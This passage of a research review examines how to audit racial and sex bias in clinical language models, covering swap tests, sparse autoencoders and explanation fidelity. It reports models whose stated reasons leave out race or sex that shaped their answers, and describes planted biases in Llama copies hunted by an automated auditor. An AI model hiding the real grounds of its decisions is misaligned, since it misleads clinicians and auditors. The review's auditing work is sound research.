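The 32 also seem to include shifts that weren't significant. The paper lists only 17 significant shifts, and words such as "cooperative" appear in the comparison with the notes but not in that list. One of the 17 concerns white women, for whom the paper gives no separate word rates. Of the other 16, 13 went in the opposite direction to the notes, which supports Soetan more strongly (*p* = 0.02 by the same coin-toss calculation). But several of the 16 repeat the same comparison, because Black men and Black women share one set of word rates. Merging them leaves 11 combinations of word and race,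 nine of which went in the opposite direction (*p* = 0.07).

The word rates are also unreliable. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 and every rate for Asian patients a multiple of 4.76, which suggests that a single occurrence of a word raises its rate by that amount. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.17 for Hispanic patients and 4.38 for white patients. The model gave it a higher probability for Hispanic men, so the audit counted a contradiction. One more occurrence in Hispanic patients' notes would have made this an agreement. On this reading, seven of the 13 contradictions would disappear if the word had occurred once more or once less.

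The result for "refused" is better supported, with about 20 occurrences in Black patients' notes compared with the 10 expected at the rate in white patients' notes. For "compliance", the paper's figures conflict. The word is more common in Black patients' notes than in white patients' in the main table (7.7 vs. 5.2), but less common in the appendix (6.4 vs. 8.2).

### Different contexts and earlier training

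The comparison would be doubtful even if the rates were accurate, because the audit measured the model's guesses in particular sentences but counted words across all kinds of notes. Soetan acknowledges this limitation.

| Type of note | "Refused" in Black patients' notes | "Refused" in white patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | 20% | 22% |
| Discharge summaries | 4% | 5% |
| All notes | 15.2% | 8.4% |

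The word "refused" is less common for Black patients in both types of note. It is more common for them overall because nursing notes make up 70% of their notes in the example and only 20% of white patients' notes. A model that had learned the pattern within each type would correctly give "refused" a lower probability for Black patients, and the audit would count this as a contradiction.

BERT had already learned from other text, including English Wikipedia, before its training on hospital notes. An association that isn't in the notes may come from that earlier text, so a mismatch with MIMIC-III doesn't show that the model created the association itself.

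The audit provides evidence that the descriptors change the model's guesses. Soetan reports that all 17 significant shifts survived a correction for multiple testing, but this is possible only if the correction counted just those 17 tests. If the audit compared each of the 12 words in its main table across seven groups, four shifts would survive a correction for all those comparisons. These are the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and Black women.

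Soetan interprets these shifts, together with a lower probability of "declined", as a tendency to portray Black patients as passive. But the inserted phrases may be unusual in the notes, which could make many verbs less likely regardless of meaning. Testing unrelated verbs and equally unusual neutral descriptors would help distinguish these explanations. The audit measured only word probabilities, so it doesn't show that any patient would get worse care.

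### Requirements for a sound test

A test for amplification needs a reference rate that the auditor can justify. Wang and Russakovsky showed this by having a BERT model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations and scoring the same outputs against three references.

| Reference for the share of men and women | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | +0.137 |
| English Wikipedia | +0.037 |
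| US employment statistics | −0.125 |

The model seems to amplify gender bias when compared with the first two references and to dampen it when compared with the third. An auditor has to compare the outputs with the training data to find out whether training added to a bias, and with the true rate in the relevant patients to find out whether the outputs are medically accurate. If the records are biased, a model can match its training data and still differ from the true rate.

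Auditors of large language models often don't have the first reference, the training data. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. They counted how often words for race appeared near the names of 18 diseases, and compared the counts with real US disease rates and with the patients GPT-4 described when asked for a typical case. Black patients were slightly over-represented in the text on hypertension and heavily over-represented in GPT-4's cases, which looks like amplification. Hispanic patients were under-represented in the text on tuberculosis but over-represented in GPT-4's cases, which looks like a reversal. Either result could change with the real training data. The word counts are also imprecise, since "black" can refer to a color instead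 of a race.

An auditor should also match the contexts, comparing the model's guesses with word rates in the same type of note and the same kind of sentence, and counting only sentences about the patient. MIMIC-III has about 2 million notes, which is enough for this comparison, at least for common words and larger groups.

Auditors can separate the effect of clinical notes from that of earlier training by testing a model before and after it trains on the notes. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) did this with SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers. The team gave the model sentences about eight topics, such as diabetes and HIV, and compared the probabilities it assigned to male and female words for the patient. Before training on MIMIC-III notes, the difference was significant for two topics, and female words were more probable in both. After training, it was significant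 for seven, and male words were more probable in all of them. Most of the relevant patients were also men for six of those seven topics, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model picked up the associations in the notes.

This evidence that a model inherits bias from its data is better than the ClinicalBERT audit's evidence against it, but the reference rate is a problem here too. The score already corrects for the model's general preference for male or female words, so the comparison should also account for the overall share of men. That share was 56% in the study's largest prediction task. Men were 55.8% of the patients with hypertension and 56.3% of those with diabetes, so neither condition was strongly associated with sex in the notes, yet the model linked both to men. The training may have added these associations, or the correction may not have fully removed the general preference.

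Finally, the test has to measure how much the difference between groups changes from the data to the model. The auditor should express the difference in the same units for both, as a ratio or a gap in percentage points, and calculate an uncertainty interval for the change. The interval has to account for the limited numbers of notes and test sentences. If the auditor can retrain the model, the interval should also account for differences between training runs, because Wang and Russakovsky found that equally accurate models can differ considerably in how much they amplify a bias.

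## Large language models: demographic effects and the reasons the models give

ClinicalBERT could only fill in hidden words, but newer language models answer clinical questions and give reasons. An auditor can test whether a patient's race or sex changes the answer, and check whether that characteristic appears in the stated reasons.

### The swap test

A swap test is a counterfactual test in which the auditor changes only the patient's race or sex. It is easier with text than with skin images, because replacing one word leaves the rest unchanged.

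Language models are difficult to audit mainly because they choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model offers an opioid to a white patient in 90% of runs. Two runs of the identical case will disagree 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the model offers the drug to an otherwise identical Black patient in 80% of runs, a run with the white patient and a run with the Black patient will disagree 26% of the time. An auditor who reported only the 26% would greatly overstate the effect of race. Every swap test needs a noise floor for comparison, which in this example is 18%. The auditor can also compare the average rates, which differ by 10 percentage points.

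Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, ran a large swap test with a noise floor. Pain is a good subject for this kind of audit because no laboratory test measures it, and US doctors undertreat it in racial and ethnic minority patients. They used six cases of their own and 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, since the same model can run with or without step-by-step reasoning.

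None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. There is good evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal, because the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale in 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases. The evidence on opioid offers is weaker, because the data couldn't rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in nine of 238 comparisons. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain also offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men. Such clear-cut cases leave little room for race to matter, so more ambiguous cases would be a harder test.

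Six differences were significant within a single configuration, and all of them favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of white men who got the high dose ranging from 6% to 93%. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed copy on a local computer, so a hospital has to audit the exact configuration it uses.

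Two details of the design affected the results. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses, so the pilot could not show whether they were biased. Later, one model seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, while ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were ordinary. If they had used only one name per group, Young and Matthews could have mistaken the effect of a particular name for an effect of race.

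In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, with and without an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Adding the opening changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

It's hard to know how much of this is due to race or sex. The study didn't measure how often the models change their answers when the same prompt is repeated, and Young and Matthews cite work in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of exact repeats. The added openings sometimes contradicted the case, as when one version described the patient as a 45-year-old white male and then as a 25-year-old woman. The study also compared each version with one that had no added opening, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model treats two groups differently. The rates for individual models, which range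 from 16% to 59% and average 36%, are also inconsistent with the total unless they count something else.

The same study looked for stereotypes in the explanations. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each explanation with the one for the original question and raised 3,128 flags, more than one for every two comparisons. No clinician checked them. In a question about a woman with double vision, one model changed its diagnosis under four of the six openings, giving the same new diagnosis each time. GPT-4o mini flagged a stereotype for the white man and the Black woman, but not for the white woman or the Hispanic woman. The flags can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they are poor evidence of how common stereotypes are.

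### Reasons that leave out the effect

Stated reasons would be more useful to an auditor if they included an effect that a swap test found. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) tested whether they do, using a related design. They asked seven models to recommend one of five invented family doctors and give a brief reason. The doctors' ratings, fees, reviews, names and other details varied randomly and independently, so any systematic difference in how often the models chose a doctor with a certain feature must come from that feature. The audit collected 40,068 usable responses.

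| Change to a doctor's profile | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (20% on average) |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −6.2 points |
| South Asian name instead of white | +2.9 points |
| Hispanic name instead of white | +2.8 points |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 points |
| Black name instead of white | +1.3 points |

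A female name had about the same effect as a $12.50 cut in the fee. Yet at most 0.03% of the stated reasons mentioned gender, and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity.

The reasons, each one or two sentences long, rarely mentioned gender even though it sometimes decided the choice, so a lack of space for anything beyond the main factors, such as ratings and price, does not seem to explain the omission. A gain of 2.5 points per profile means that female doctors received about 53% of the recommendations, whereas a neutral model would have given them 50%. Gender therefore changed the choice in at least 3% of cases. If it had appeared in the reason each time, it would have appeared about 100 times as often as it did.

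Gillani and Baig conclude that regulators should rely on repeated behavioral audits instead of requiring models to explain themselves. A rule based on the models' own explanations would have missed every demographic effect in their study. An update can change a model's preferences without notice, so an audit soon goes out of date. The study's profiles and prompts are fixed, so an auditor can run the same test on each new release. In a small trial with 50 sets of profiles per model, four newer Claude models favored East Asian names, unlike the seven models in the main study.

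This is a strong argument against accepting a model's own account as proof of fairness. But behavioral audits may not be enough either, because they test only the properties the auditor thought to vary. An audit that varies only names will miss a model's response to dialect or insurance. The results also differed significantly between names within the same group, so the demographic effects partly reflect the particular names used. And a behavioral audit can measure an effect without showing where in the model it arises, which a developer may need to know to fix it. Regulators could instead ask for explanations drawn from a model's internal activations, which don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

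### Finding race and sex inside a model

Activation patching is one way to get such an explanation. The researcher runs a model on two texts, copies some internal activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where models represent patient gender and race. Gender was concentrated in the middle layers, and patching there reliably changed the gender of patients in generated case descriptions. It also affected predictions of depression risk. Race was more spread out, and patching could change it only to a degree.

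Patching shows where information is, but the activations themselves are hard to read because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word:

$$h \approx Wz + b$$

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *z* is the list of features, each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has features for kidney disease in the direction (1, 0), diabetes in the direction (0, 1) and pregnancy in the direction (0.6, 0.8). With *b* = 0, the activations (3, 4) could be 3 units of kidney disease plus 4 of diabetes, or 5 units of pregnancy. Training favors descriptions with few active features, so the autoencoder would activate only the pregnancy feature.

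Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that labels based on general text can mislead in medicine. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 model had a label about vehicle maintenance but responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes.

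They then looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white from discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both sizes of Gemma 2 that they tested, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, an association that no swap test would have revealed directly.

To check whether the feature affected the output, Ahsan and Wallace increased its value and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the written reasoning mentioned race as a factor.

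These numbers exaggerate the effect of race in normal use. The team chose the strength of the change partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The feature also partly represents violence and prison, so increasing it may have suggested violence to the model directly. A swap test on the same question would show how much the patient's race matters by itself.

When the models invented a typical patient with a given condition, removing the feature reduced bias more than instructing them to avoid stereotypes.

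| Condition | Black patients, unaltered model | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing race-related features largely failed on more realistic tasks, in which the models had to judge a patient's risk from a hospital summary or decide whether to give pain medication. The team stated each patient's race in the text and removed every feature related to race (seven or nine, depending on the model). In three of the five tests, the gap between Black and white patients didn't change. The largest gap was for fibroids, where the odds of a "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for Black patients, and removal reduced this only to about 1.6. Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap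 in four tests, but overcorrected in the cocaine test.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is mixed up with medical concepts and spread over many features. If so, removing it completely would also remove information the model needs. Sparse autoencoders were therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for repairing the model.

### Searching for a planted bias

Researchers can test audits of language models on a planted bias, as they did with heat maps. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained known biases into copies of Llama 3.1 8B to serve as positive controls. They kept 163 copies in which the training had worked, each with one of three biases that could override the clinical evidence.

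The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4. It was told only that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. It started with ten of the model's answers and could query the model for up to 15 turns, including with cases it wrote itself. A third model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 against the true bias. The study reports these scores but not the share of biases the auditor found.

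The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The models' written reasoning shows why.

| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning used the patient's race, sex or age |
|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

The auditor scored higher on models whose reasoning revealed the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is the best evidence against dismissing stated reasons altogether. The team had trained the models only on answers, so the training didn't teach them to disclose the bias. But reasoning that doesn't mention age is no evidence that age had no effect, since the reasoning for more than nine in ten age-biased answers didn't mention it.

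Internal tools helped with some biases but not others. Sparse autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and a third tool all improved the auditor's scores for the race bias. The Jacobian lens lists words that the internal activations make more likely. For one model it listed "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. The third tool, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one case, the altered model invented a lithium prescription. The auditor pursued a false theory about bipolar disorder, never tested age, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

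These results probably make auditing look easier than it is. The models with a race or age bias gave the biased answer to at least 60% of the relevant questions, while the tilts in the recommendations of doctors were only one to three percentage points. All 163 models were biased, so the study doesn't show how often the auditor would wrongly call a fair model biased. On the other hand, without the internal tools the auditor used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, so a more persistent auditor might find more.

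### Teams of models

Developers also combine several copies of a model in a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion corrects bias, using 120 real emergency cases in which they changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model first judged each case separately, then read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their judgments. The study covered five models and four patterns of communication, with three runs of each combination.

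In 57 of the 60 runs, the team gave Black patients more urgent triage on average than otherwise identical white patients. The other three runs showed no difference. The average gap was 0.044 levels on a five-level scale, equivalent to moving about one Black patient in 23 up a level. This can harm other patients, because an emergency department that sees one patient sooner makes another wait. The direction is very consistent, although the 60 runs aren't independent because they all used the same 120 cases.

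The paper also claims that every model has a communication pattern that amplifies the gap, but the evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after the discussion. The copies give their first answers before they communicate, so the pattern can't affect those answers. Yet for one model, the gap in the first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns, so chance alone can produce differences as large as those the paper attributes to communication.

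The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem here either. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two models and asked every copy to explain its answer. The final triage level differed between versions of the same patient in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race. Comparing accuracy for Black and white patients would also have missed the problem, because the model teams' triage was about equally close to the hospital's for both groups.

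In one communication pattern, a gap in imaging tests that favored men appeared during the discussion but was gone by the final decision. An audit of the final output would miss this gap, though it would not have changed any patient's care. It could affect care if a developer later shortened the discussion to save money.

Wang and colleagues couldn't correct the bias at the final step. Adding an instruction to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from that step's input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because race had already influenced the triage levels being combined. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

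The paper recommends giving each copy a different version of the case, with the patient described as Black in one and white in another. When all the copies could read each other's answers, this reduced the gap between those two copies by 67% to 94%. The team then makes only one decision per case, so its final answer can't differ by stated race. Removing race from the case first is simpler and has the same effect, and it barely changed accuracy. But neither method is sure to work on real hospital notes, which can reveal a patient's race through names and other details.

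## Explanations in use: accuracy across groups and clinicians facing a biased model

When a language model explains an answer, it often leaves out something that influenced that answer. Other kinds of explanation can be wrong too, and some are wrong more often for one group of patients than for another, which can mislead an auditor comparing the groups. Even an accurate explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it, and researchers have tested whether clinicians do.

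### Fidelity gaps

Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, called a surrogate. A small decision tree can imitate the model for all patients at once. The popular method LIME instead fits a new linear surrogate for each patient, using the model's outputs on many slightly altered copies of that patient's data. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's output, and a fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

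Suppose a hospital has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B. The surrogate makes the same decision as the model about whether to flag a patient for 760 patients in group A (95%) and 150 in group B (75%). Overall fidelity is 91%, which overstates fidelity in group B by 16 points. The gap between the groups is 20 points. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure both the gap between overall fidelity and the worst group's fidelity and the gap between groups.

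How the disagreements affect an audit depends on their direction. In every row of this table, the model and the surrogate each flag 30% of group A, and they disagree about 50 patients in group B.

| Disagreements in group B | Model flags in group B | Surrogate flags in group B | Auditor's conclusion from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 flagged only by the model, 5 only by the surrogate | 30% | 10% | A gap, although there is none |
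| 5 flagged only by the model, 45 only by the surrogate | 10% | 30% | No gap, although there is one |
| 25 flagged only by the model, 25 only by the surrogate | 30% | 30% | No gap, which is correct |

Balagopalan and colleagues express this as a general rule:

$$(\bar e_A - \bar e_B) - (\bar m_A - \bar m_B) = \bar r_A - \bar r_B$$

Here $\bar e_A$ is the share of group A that the surrogate flags, $\bar m_A$ is the share that the model flags, and $\bar r_A = \bar e_A - \bar m_A$. In the top row, the model has no gap between groups, but the surrogate flags 20 points too few patients in group B, so it shows a gap of 20 points. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the surrogate flags too many or too few patients in each group, as well as how often it is wrong.

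### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps in four datasets, one of them medical. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each and explained the predictions with four methods. These are the gaps for LIME, measured by how often it agreed with the model.

| Prediction and groups | Gap with logistic regression | Gap with neural network |
|---|---|---|
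| High income, women and men | 2.4 points | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam, five racial groups | 1.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care, women and men | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

The gaps in agreement were small in the intensive-care data, but high agreement is easy to reach when most patients survive. The model and the surrogate can predict the same outcome for nearly all patients and still rank them differently. When a decision tree approximated the logistic regression, the gap between women and men was 1.2 points in agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC.

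SHAP had no gap between the two groups when it used all the features. Shapley values always add up to the prediction, which guarantees this result, so it doesn't show that the individual attributions are equally informative for both groups. Gaps appeared when the team kept only some of the features, as people usually do to make an explanation readable.

The team narrowed the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets by giving extra weight to the cases that LIME had at first got wrong. Training decision trees on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority, so an auditor can't guess which group to check.

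To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the officer's accuracy between women and men. But the team based the officer's response to explanations on studies of a different task, so the simulation shows what would happen if people reacted the same way here.

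### Where the gaps come from

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated 20,000 people and changed one property of the data at a time to look for the causes of gaps in explanation fidelity. The table shows LIME's fidelity gap for neural networks.

| Property of the data | Milder case | Gap | More severe case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
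| Sample size | Group is 50% of the training data | 0.19 points | Group is 5% | 0.19 points |
| Covariate shift | Training data cover the group's full range | 0.18 points | They cover 20% of it | 0.84 points |
| Omitted variable | Model receives an important feature | 0.09 points | Model doesn't receive it | 1.55 points |
| Concept shift | Moderate | 3.70 points | High | 27.63 points |

Covariate shift here means that the training data leave out some kinds of people in one group. Concept shift means that the same feature relates differently to the outcome in each group. Concept shift had by far the largest effect, but only on neural networks. With logistic regression, the gap stayed below one point. This is probably because a neural network can learn a sharply curved rule that LIME's linear surrogate can't fit.

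Including group membership in the network's inputs reduced the gap from 27.63 to 5.92 points under high concept shift. Under covariate shift, where membership had no direct effect on the outcome, it raised the gap from 0.84 to 4.46 points. So there is no general rule for whether a model should receive race or sex if the aim is equally faithful explanations.

Concept shift is plausible in medicine, where groups differ in their access to care, and auditors most need reliable explanations in such situations. But the simulation used only three input variables, and the team's results on real income data partly contradicted it. For example, leaving out nationality reduced the neural network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas leaving out an important feature increased the gap in the simulation. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the findings on omitted variables as consistent.

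*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared six attribution methods on five language models. Two of its three datasets consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words. All six methods showed statistically significant differences between male and female sentences, including differences in fidelity, even when the models had learned only from data the team considered unbiased. The team concludes that the differences come mainly from the explanation methods. None of the tasks was medical, and with more than 1,600 pairs per dataset, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

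### Heat maps in dense breasts

A heat map can miss a tumour and still be faithful to the model. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined this with 1,345 mammogram images of cancers from 751 patients. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide them. Three networks classified the images, and Jaheen counted a hit when the brightest point of a heat map lay within 5 mm of the cancer.

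Grad-CAM maps hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. The gap arose partly because clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the heat maps highlighted less clearly than solid lumps, made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts and 32% in the others. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the gap from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points, and it wasn't significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

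The networks also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. When Jaheen filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue, the malignancy score fell less than in other breasts. Some maps may therefore have missed the cancer because the network was using something else. In a separate test of whether the maps marked the pixels that the network used, no gap remained significant after adjustment. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. An auditor who blamed the heat maps and replaced them with a method that always outlined the tumour would have hidden a weakness in the networks.

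### Equal explanations and accurate ones

Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of fair explanations. People who are alike in everything relevant to the task should get the same explanations, whatever their group:

$$P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

Here *E* is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant features, and *a* and *b* two groups. They derive five requirements from this, including one for which they know of no metric: people in every group should be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

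Equal explanations can conflict with accurate ones. Suppose a model adds five points of risk for women. A faithful explanation shows those points for a woman but not for an otherwise identical man. It therefore fails the definition of equal explanations, but the difference lets an auditor find the bias. An explanation that left out the five points would meet the definition and hide the bias. When explanations are unequal, the auditor has to check whether the model or the explanation method is responsible. The auditor also has to decide which features are relevant, a choice that can't be made from the data.

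Equal scores don't guarantee equal explanations either, because differences in attribution between groups can cancel out, as they did in the simulation of loan applicants. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) shows that if a network's last layer is linear, these differences also add up to the gap in average score between groups with the same diagnosis. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

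### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice a model's faulty reasoning if they could see it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do notice faulty reasoning when they can see it.

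The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

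One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another planted bias depended on body-mass index. For the age bias, the heat maps came from a network that the team had trained to predict age, so they highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. These heat maps were correct, and clinicians could recognize the highlighted features as irrelevant to pneumonia.

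Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. A partial benefit is still possible, because the top of the interval, 7.2 points, is a large part of the 11.3 points lost. Even with heat maps, clinicians were much less accurate than they had been without AI.

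The study used written cases, so clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask a radiologist. If clinicians followed a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, they would probably create a disparity by age, but the study measured overall accuracy and did not compare groups of patients.

### Later evidence

Most later studies also found that explanations improved accuracy little or not at all. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it did increase clinicians' trust and confidence. That added trust could be harmful if the model is biased.

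The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps wasn't statistically significant, but accuracy with predictions was already high enough that even useful heat maps might not have made a measurable difference.

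Wrong advice can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The simulated system gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead its users.

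Some studies suggest that explanations can help people resist wrong advice:

- In a study of genetic syndromes, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), wrong predictions reduced participants' confidence more when explanations came with them (by 0.154, compared with 0.056 without). The uncertainty was large, and the authors want a bigger study to confirm it.
- *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that some people who had made a wrong judgment about a radiology report corrected it after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. They were members of the public, who may respond differently from clinicians.
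- *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians did better with explanations at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Its summary combines the two, so the improvement could have come mostly from accepting more of the correct ones.

These results concern wrong answers in individual cases, so they don't contradict the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which tested a model that made the same kind of mistake whenever a patient had a certain characteristic.

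### One patient or thousands

A clinician at the bedside usually can't see such a pattern. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients aged 80 or over have pneumonia, and a hospital's pneumonia model flags all 300 along with 630 of the other 700. A clinician treating an 84-year-old sees one high score and a heat map that highlights the bones. The patient may well have pneumonia, and the map could be a single odd result. An auditor with all the records sees a false positive rate of 90% in these patients, which would stand out if the rate in younger patients were 15%.

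Heat maps can then suggest a cause. If most older patients' maps are bright over the bones, the auditor can test whether the model relies on signs of age. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes an intensive care model that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. A clinician may find this reasonable when looking at one dying patient. An auditor who finds the visit among the strongest predictors for thousands of patients can ask how the model would perform in a hospital where priests visit less often, or for patients of other religions.

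*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 online workers in which some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness in a whole model and others were better at exposing it in particular cases. The workers weren't clinicians or professional auditors, but the result is a reason not to judge explanations for audits by how well they work at the bedside, the only use the 2023 trial tested.

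A 2025 checklist for clinical AI, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommends combining explanations of the whole model with fairness metrics. It treats disproportionately high importance for features such as race or sex as a possible sign of bias. Low importance doesn't show that a model is fair, however, since the care-management score was biased even though it didn't use race. The checklist also suggests comparing the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions, though it warns that these often overlap.

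Averaging explanations over thousands of cases removes most random error, but it doesn't remove an error that consistently goes one way in one group, as in the example where the surrogate flagged too few patients in group B. Auditors should therefore measure fidelity separately in each group before they compare average explanations.
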